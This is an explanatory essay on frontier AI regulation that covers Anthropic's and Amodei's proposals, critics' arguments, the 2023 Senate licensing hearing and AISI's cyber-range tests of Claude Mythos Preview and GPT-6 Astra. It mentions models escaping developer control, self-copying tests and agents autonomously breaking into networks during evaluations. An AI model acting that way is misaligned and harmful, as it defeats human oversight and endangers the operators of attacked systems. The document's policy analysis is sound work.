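# Whether recent AI capability gains justify regulation, and what rules for frontier AI would have to target

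## The argument for regulating frontier AI, and the terms it uses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft contracts, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all make such models. Existing law already covers much of what people do with them. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not it involves a model. Researchers, legislators and some of the companies now want additional duties that apply to the most capable models and the firms that build them. The dispute is over whether the evidence supports binding rules now, which developers and capabilities the rules should cover, and whether the companies asking for rules are shaping them in their own favour.

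### Whom a rule covers, and what triggers it

A developer trains a model, a deployer puts it to use, and a user types the requests. A hospital that runs a model over patient records is a deployer. One company can fill all three roles. When Anthropic's engineers write code with one of its unreleased Claude models, that is internal deployment, and a rule that applies only from public release does not cover it.

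The developer has the model's test results, but the deployer knows the setting in which it is used. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a law can make developers responsible for risks specific to settings they cannot foresee. The developer also loses control of an open-weight model once it is released, because anyone can download and alter its trained parameters.

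A rule needs a trigger, the condition that decides when its duties begin. A compute threshold applies once the computation used to train a model passes a set total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). An entity-based trigger applies to a company because of its revenue or research spending, regardless of the properties of any one model. A capability threshold applies when testing shows a dangerous level of ability, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. Developers can calculate compute in advance, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Capability is closer to what people fear, but measuring it requires a test that works.

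Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules based on both compute and company size. They would cover a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with no sales and a $300 million budget would be exempt even if it trained a highly capable model with twice that compute. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Exempting small firms may help them less than it appears to. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue cut-offs in existing state laws free them from the burden of those laws.

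### Four premises

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the fullest current statement of the case for regulation. Like most versions of the argument, it depends on four premises. The first is that frontier models are reaching the point where they can do serious harm or help people do it. The second is that the harm falls on people other than the AI company and its customer. The third is that competition and self-interest lead companies to take too little care voluntarily. The fourth is that a rule can be targeted well enough to prevent more harm than it causes. Any one of these could be false even if the others are true, and each has to be judged on different evidence.

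Legislators have put numbers on what counts as a "serious" capability. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Good evidence of such a capability would be a test in which the model completes a whole attack, a trial comparing people working with and without its help, or a real incident. Exam-style scores are weaker evidence. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is little evidence of its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall and leaves out most of what lawyers do. The same caution applies to a model's answers to questions about pathogens.

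Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. If someone uses a model to shut down a water utility, the town suffers, and the model's price doesn't reflect that harm. If the loss fell on the customer instead, the customer could pay for a safer product or go elsewhere. So it matters who has borne the damage in actual incidents, and whether victims can trace it to a developer and win compensation. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and did well, while Cruise and Uber's unit took more risks and fell behind. In social media, the market did not reward safety, in part because nobody could firmly attribute the harms to a product. A cyberattack planned with a model's help looks more like the social media case, since the attacker has good reason to hide the tool. Even in the car example, a regulator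 played a part, since by their account Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence.

Whether companies will take enough care voluntarily is harder to judge. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, grant that AI companies have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations, but expect competitive pressure to make them spend too little on safety. The answer depends on whether companies keep promises that put them at a disadvantage when their rivals do not. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay "very substantial in a race" whose American contestants are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic accepted this delay without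 a law to compel it, but the size of the sacrifice is a reason to doubt that every competitor will do the same. In Amodei's view, one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wrote that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" in a post quoted by CFO Dive.

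The case for regulation also depends on whether the rule's trigger catches the dangerous models and few others, whether the required tests distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and whether a criminal can get the same capability from a model the rule does not cover. Much of this becomes clear only once a law is in force. Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety framework, a published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do about them, is discouraging. Amodei writes that when a company fixes such a list in advance, requirements that matter little can end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers turn out not to be on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times. Laws are much harder to revise than a company's framework.

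A capability gain therefore does not by itself establish a need for regulation, although people often argue straight from one to the other. Fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Anyone could download them, and they became standard defensive tools without any extraordinary restriction. A capability can help defenders as much as attackers, and even one that favours attackers does not settle which remedy to choose. After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in spring 2026, the US administration proposed vetting models before release, in a process similar to drug approval; the title of the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes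 a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* points to a different priority. A capability gain does make it more serious to be wrong about the other premises, such as whether developers are careful, because carelessness hardly matters when a model can do little damage.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei now asks for binding rules, but Anthropic first favoured transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company thought that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or misbehave on its own in ways that could threaten humanity. It did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report critical incidents, so that legislators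 could use what they learned to write narrower laws later. It backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

Some people who share Amodei's worries thought this far too slow. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California did not pass its light transparency law until September 2025. If "powerful AI" was one or two years off, as Amodei estimated, there was little time left for a second, stricter round of legislation.

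By June 2026 Amodei had moved on to the second round because, in his view, Mythos Preview proved that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. He names four risks for mandatory testing: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting outside its developer's control) and automated AI research that could speed up the rest. He writes that the risks are "clearly here", but he shows this only for cyberattack, where he can point to an existing model. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. For automated research, he refers to early data from inside Anthropic.

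Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Aeroplanes are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed, so the state requires tests and can ground a type that fails. Similarly, a government agency or private bodies authorised by the government would test each AI model above a compute threshold for the four risks, and the government could block or reverse its release. Anthropic's framework leaves open how strong that power should be. One option would require the agency to go to court for every remedy. Another would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger.

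The comparison with aviation is weaker in two respects. First, aircraft inspectors apply standards that draw on a century of crashes, whereas Anthropic concedes that a mature body of independent AI evaluators does not yet exist. Second, an airworthiness certificate concerns whether the aircraft will fail, which resembles loss of control of an AI system but not misuse. Testing AI for cyberattack and biological weapons risks is mostly about what a hostile customer might do, and nobody expects an airworthiness certificate to stop a hijacker.

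Amodei went further on 30 November 2026, in an essay with five principles for legislation. As InfoCom lists them, developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them, and would undergo mandatory testing. They would give evaluators the same access as employees and wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors. The government could stop training as well as release when capabilities outpaced safeguards. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

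Amodei runs Anthropic, which these rules would cover and which has been listed on the stock market since November 2026. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had already advised policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously and with "healthy skepticism", given what he stands to gain. The charge that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its lead needs its own evidence, and we can't judge from it whether the four premises are true.

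### The case against

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case for the opposing view. They call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. Their main distinction is between what a model can do and what people actually use it for. A new capability has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, because factories had to change their layout to benefit from it. In medicine and other dangerous fields, regulation and the fear of error already slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should mostly regulate uses, since benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, and that existing rules in most high-risk sectors apply whether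 or not anyone uses AI.

They also doubt that a model can be made safe against misuse. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and the request doesn't show which, because the harm depends on the rest of the attacker's plan. Restrictions on the model will therefore either obstruct honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters and checks on orders of synthetic DNA work against attackers whether or not they use AI. Nobody has a grounded probability for an AI catastrophe, since there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, so they also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. According to a review in Jotwell, the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

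However, slow adoption offers little protection against criminals. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but argued that its cyber and biological dangers justified extraordinary regulation. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they base their case on the balance between attack and defence instead. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

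Amodei's June proposal is based partly on forecasts, and to address misuse it would restrict developers because of what criminals might do with their systems. But he asks Congress to pass a statute, which is the normal process, and a developer that loses control of its own system is hardly an innocent party.

Narayanan and Kapoor's practical objection is harder to answer. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so holding a closed model back would delay the spread of its capabilities only that long. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models as well, and then perhaps published research. The US government tried something similar with encryption software, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into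 resilience, the capacity to withstand an attack and recover, above all in schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot defend themselves now. They admit that the federal government has done little of this and is not well known for doing it well. They also accept that testing before release could help by giving defenders a head start.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to resilience, and Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The two sides disagree about whether a government should be able to withhold a model, and about loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative because the true risk may be zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting a risk aside for that reason. The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke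 into real systems during tests are directly relevant to this disagreement, and they came to light after both of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays.

Amodei himself states two older objections to regulating any new technology. One, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules are often both burdensome and ineffective. The other, called the Collingridge dilemma after the technology scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and by the time they are plain the technology is hard to change. The dilemma leaves open whether it is worse to regulate too early or too late. Opponents of regulation tend to stress the difficulty of foresight, since a law written in ignorance may miss its target and then prove hard to repeal, while supporters stress the difficulty of changing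 a technology later.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they decide whether to, by collecting information from developers, building the capacity to test models and writing definitions that an agency can update quickly. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers, and little would be lost if the danger never came. But preparation does not stop a danger that has already arrived. Officials may also intervene without a statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* recounts how the White House intervened over the release of Mythos with no specific power to block it and no stated threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anyone who weighs the costs of a statute therefore has to compare it with this kind of informal control as well as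 with a free market.

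## The 2023 Senate hearing and the proposal to license powerful models

Congress heard a proposal to license powerful AI models three years before the White House improvised an informal licence. On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a well-known critic of the field. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), begins with the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read out in his voice.

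Senators of both parties regretted how Congress had handled social media. Congress had left the platforms largely unregulated, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shielded them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Several senators said they did not want to repeat the mistake. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

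### What the witnesses asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Experts independent of the company and the agency would also audit the results.

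Altman's written proposals were less definite. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. Registration alone would require a company to inform the government about a model, but not to get its permission. In *Questions for the Record*, his 22 June answers to senators' follow-up questions, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing together, but only for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. He told the hearing that he did not want to slow down start-ups, independent researchers or open-source projects.

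Marcus wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new medicines, a monitoring agency that could recall a product after release, and public money for research on trustworthy AI. He also wanted independent scientists to examine models before wide release. A company might release a model to a million or even 10 million people and watch for problems, he said, but not to 100 million without outside review. A threshold based on the number of users suits the harms that worried him most, such as misinformation and bad medical advice, because they grow with the audience. It would miss a dangerous model that a developer used only internally or sold to a few dozen customers.

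IBM disagreed with both men. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) compared AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and the rules for each product depend mainly on its purpose. She therefore wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones. Congress would list the high-risk uses, such as decisions on credit, housing or employment. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and test high-risk uses for bias and other effects on the public.

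Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the United States needed a new agency, and she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. Senator Chris Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. She conceded that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence.

### How a licence would work

The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript and Altman's written answers contain most of the steps of a licensing system, though nobody at the hearing described one from start to finish.

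A licensing law first has to say who must apply for a licence. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on this, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest to set, but would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a capability threshold because it would be more accurate. Ossoff asked which capabilities, and Altman offered two examples off the cuff: manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour, and helping to create new biological agents. Five weeks later, he still considered the definition of a covered model one of the open questions.

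Altman's proposal covered both development and release, and an agency would have different information at each stage. Before training there is no model to test, so the agency would have to rely on the planned compute, the developer's security and its plans for testing. It could apply a capability threshold at this stage only by predicting what the model would be able to do. After training, the agency could examine the model itself, but a licence required only for release would come too late to cover internal deployment or prevent earlier theft of the model.

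The developer would then submit its test results and a risk assessment. Marcus wanted the developer to make a "safety case", an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders to review it. The agency would grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, such as stronger security.

A licensing agency would have found it hard to set a pass mark in 2023. Altman said that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets for its own releases, such as the percentage of requests in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. A company can make its own decisions that way, but an agency that refuses a licence may have to defend the refusal in court, where it would need a standard that others could apply with the same result.

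Altman compared the scheme to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, but these industries are licensed in different ways. A bank can offer many products under one licence, while a drug company needs approval for each new drug. If AI licences worked like drug approvals, the agency would have to decide when an updated model counted as a new one. OpenAI's own rough rule was to test new models extensively, run only some of the tests on small changes to existing models, and send models with much greater capabilities to a safety board.

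Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman agreed that it should have that power. A developer can immediately cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but withdrawing the licence for an open-weight model has no effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

Registration is a much lighter requirement than licensing. The developer tells an authority that the model exists, and perhaps how it was trained and tested, and can then proceed without approval. The government learns about the model in advance but cannot stop its release unless another law gives it that power. Another option is to set safety standards and punish developers who break them. Careful firms then avoid delay, and the agency does not have to review every model. However, the agency might act only after harm has occurred, and a fine does little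 good if the harm is irreversible.

Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, preferred lawsuits. He said that the industries agencies regulate usually end up controlling them, so Congress should let anyone harmed by generative AI sue the company. Marcus answered that a case can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley thought the threat of lawsuits alone would change behaviour, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. His remedy works best when the victim knows which company to sue, as with a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but works badly when an anonymous attacker hides which model he used.

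Licensing puts the greatest demands on the government because officials must decide before a model can be released. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around" them unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. Altman also saw a danger that heavy rules would let China move ahead, and another that smaller firms couldn't afford to comply as OpenAI could. Marcus called the second danger a form of regulatory capture.

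### The case in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Two months after the hearing, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) gave a fuller argument for regulating models than the senators had heard. Some of its contributors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument rests on three difficulties, and the hearing had included an example of each.

Dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. Developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, and users may discover further abilities after release by giving it new instructions or tools. Marcus said that OpenAI had released plugins for ChatGPT about a month after GPT-4, then its most advanced model. Within weeks, other people had built Auto-GPT, a program that gave such models access to the internet and to source code. Even careful tests of GPT-4 alone would not have covered everything that Auto-GPT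 could do with it. A licence granted only once, at release, would likewise fail to account for abilities that emerge later.

A deployed model is also hard to keep safe. In his written testimony, Altman reported OpenAI's own figure that GPT-4 refused to produce disallowed content more than 99 percent of the time. If half of one percent of attempts succeeded, a million attempts would still produce disallowed content 5,000 times, and an attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again.

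The last difficulty is that models spread when developers publish them, thieves steal them, or competitors reproduce them. OpenAI shared GPT-4's trained parameters only with its partner Microsoft, partly to protect its intellectual property, but a licence in one country cannot make a foreign developer keep its parameters private. Altman thought the United States could use its influence over the chip supply chain to set standards that other countries would have to follow.

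Anderljung and colleagues proposed three building blocks in response: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply. Options for the last include licensing and giving a supervisory authority the power to enforce standards. Their initial standards included risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring after release. An agency can't sensibly license models until it has standards to judge them by, and it can't write good standards without knowing how developers build and test them. On that reasoning, registration was the more realistic first step in 2023.

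### Regulating the model or the use

Suppose a general-purpose model can find security flaws in a program's code. A hospital could use it to repair its records system, and an extortionist could use it to break into the same system.

Montgomery's approach would put the duties on whoever uses the model for a listed high-risk purpose. If Congress listed security testing of medical systems, a hospital using a model for that purpose would have to assess the risks, test the model in that setting and monitor the results. That could prevent an accident, such as a badly supervised scan that shuts down equipment on a ward. But these rules would add almost nothing against an extortionist, who is already breaking the law and would not comply with them. They also would not cover an intrusion that happens while the developer is testing the model, before any customer has it.

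A rule on models would require developers to test, before release, how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Depending on the results, a developer might have to limit access to vetted security teams, monitor for suspicious requests or delay the release. These steps can hinder an extortionist even if nobody ever identifies him. But the rule would not protect a hospital that used an approved model carelessly, and it would not cover an equally capable model that fell below the threshold or came from abroad. Delaying a release could also do harm, because it keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers.

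Senator Mazie Hirono thought that AI was too versatile to regulate only by use, because the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery's wrench analogy has a related weakness, because the flaw-finding model supplies expertise, while a wrench adds little to what a criminal already knows how to do. But Montgomery was right that AI is no excuse under existing law. A bank that discriminates in lending is responsible whether a person or a program made the decision, and licensing the underlying model would not protect the applicant.

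Montgomery's and Altman's positions also overlapped. Montgomery wanted to require developers to disclose technical information about a model's performance and training data, however the model was used. Altman told Ossoff that the law should limit both what a deployed model can do and what it does. Rules on use suit harms that come through an identifiable hospital, bank or employer, but only a rule on the developer can do much about a hidden attacker. In 2023 it was still unclear whether any model was useful enough to such an attacker to justify requiring a licence.

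### How much was evidence and how much was forecast

Witnesses and senators gave plenty of evidence of harm, but little of it concerned catastrophe. Marcus described a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article, and another that seemed to have played a part in a suicide. Senator Amy Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a Minnesota polling place, and it directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marcus also cited research, not yet peer-reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views.

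Senate Judiciary Committee members noticed that none of this supported a licence for the most powerful models in particular. When Hirono said that she couldn't imagine a workable licensing scheme, Altman answered that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), not for what current models could do. He was not sure how far off such systems were. He also said that OpenAI saw no danger serious enough to stop it from training its next model.

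OpenAI had some evidence on dangerous capabilities. It had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before release, had outside experts test whether it would help with weapons, among other things, and arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to run a preliminary test of whether it could carry out certain actions on its own. Altman presented this work as proof of the company's care and did not claim that any test had found a catastrophic capability. The argument for licensing thus rested almost entirely on a forecast that later models would be dangerous. That was weak support for a power to forbid training or release, at a time when, as Amodei later admitted, Anthropic did not know how to test for the risks that worried it. A forecast can still justify preparation, and Anderljung and colleagues had good reasons to expect surprises.

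The forecast about cyber risk has held up best. Marcus said Auto-GPT frightened him because software with access to the internet and to source code could have security consequences that were hard to predict. The vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026, and the AI agents that broke into real systems during tests, support his concern. Altman's expectation that a compute threshold might have to come down has also held up, since Anthropic now gives the same warning about its own proposed threshold. If Narayanan and Kapoor are correct about how closely open-weight models follow the best closed ones, Anderljung and colleagues were right to worry about the spread of models.

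Other predictions from the hearing have held up less well or remain unsettled. Marcus told the senators that AI threatened democracy itself, and Altman called manipulation of voters one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. Nobody has shown that AI-generated falsehoods decided the 2024 election. Whether models give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, one of Altman's two suggested thresholds, is still in dispute. Marcus supposed AGI might be 50 years away, and nothing since has made that a safe assumption for legislators. Senator Cory Booker dismissed the idea of a pause, saying "Nobody's pausing", whereas Altman expected developers would sometimes need to stop when they found something they did not understand. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to put off training its next model fits Altman's prediction better, although one company's delay is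 far from the industry-wide pause Booker had in mind.

At the time of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported "no immediate sign" of sweeping new AI rules from Congress. In July the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, and the subcommittee met again four days later. *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI. By September Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed a legislative framework, and Smith's *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023) gave the subcommittee Microsoft's initial thoughts on it.

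Senators agreed that Congress should do something but disagreed on what. At the May hearing alone, Graham wanted a licensing agency, Hawley preferred lawsuits, and Kennedy was not sure he agreed with safety reviews before release. Durbin had said that the Senate's job was to slow things down. Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI models, and by the time a 2026 bill revived the idea, Altman had changed his position.

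## Cyberattack capability in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Cyberattack is the one dangerous capability where the case for rules no longer rests mainly on forecasts. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 it made its cyber tests much harder, and the newest models passed them sooner than AISI had expected.

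### Simulated attacks in April and May 2026

AISI uses two kinds of test, capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, the model has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, linking dozens of steps across several machines.

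AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first tests of the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises, and no model completed an expert-level exercise before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed expert-level exercises 73 percent of the time. AISI then tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

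Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That increase alone is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the two versions were equally good. The results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence. This range simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier version had never finished it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so two companies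 now had models that could finish it.

AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

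The exact rate is uncertain because the tests had too few difficult tasks. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. But the general pace does not depend on one model, since leaving out any single model from the data before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks set by METR, a research non-profit.

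Three conditions made both ranges easier to attack: the model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy, the harder range of December 2026

AISI's next major test, a range named Zero Energy, addressed part of that question. AISI's researchers spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that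 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems but gave them no hints about how to do it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that Zero Energy also differs from The Last Ones in that its designers did not deliberately plant a route to the goal. A model that solves a range with a planted route may only have recognised a familiar kind of puzzle. To solve Zero Energy, a model had to find a weakness that the designers did not know they had left.

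GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail sometimes, but a model that succeeded less than 78 percent of the time would have at most about a one in 20 chance of 12 straight successes. According to Help Net Security, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

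A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models too much initial access to internal systems, although they still had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Automated defences were running, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a competent security team many chances to notice it. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

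Other limits of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. Help Net Security notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Real networks also contain old and neglected machines, which Zero Energy did not. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help.

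A model that fails against most defences could still be useful to criminals, because each attempt is cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. If a gang paid that much to attack each of 1,000 companies and one attempt in a hundred worked, it would break into ten companies for $168,000, or $16,800 each. The number of companies and the success rate are invented for illustration, and a gang would have other costs, such as getting a first foothold in each network.

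### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk three months before AISI published the Zero Energy result. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*, a model is "High" if it could make existing threats worse and "Critical" if it could create entirely new ways to cause serious harm.

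SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* describes two ways a model can reach Critical for cyber risk. It can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, across many well-defended systems. Or it can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction.

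OpenAI began changing its work in response to the threshold before anyone was sure that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* explains that in early August, internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extended the concern to every stage of training.

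On 1 September OpenAI made the designation definite. *Path to Astra* (2026) bases it on the first of the two routes to Critical, reporting that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. AISI's result is closer to the second route, since the models attacked one hardened network with only an objective as instruction. It does not quite meet the definition, because the setup error let them skip the first stage of the attack.

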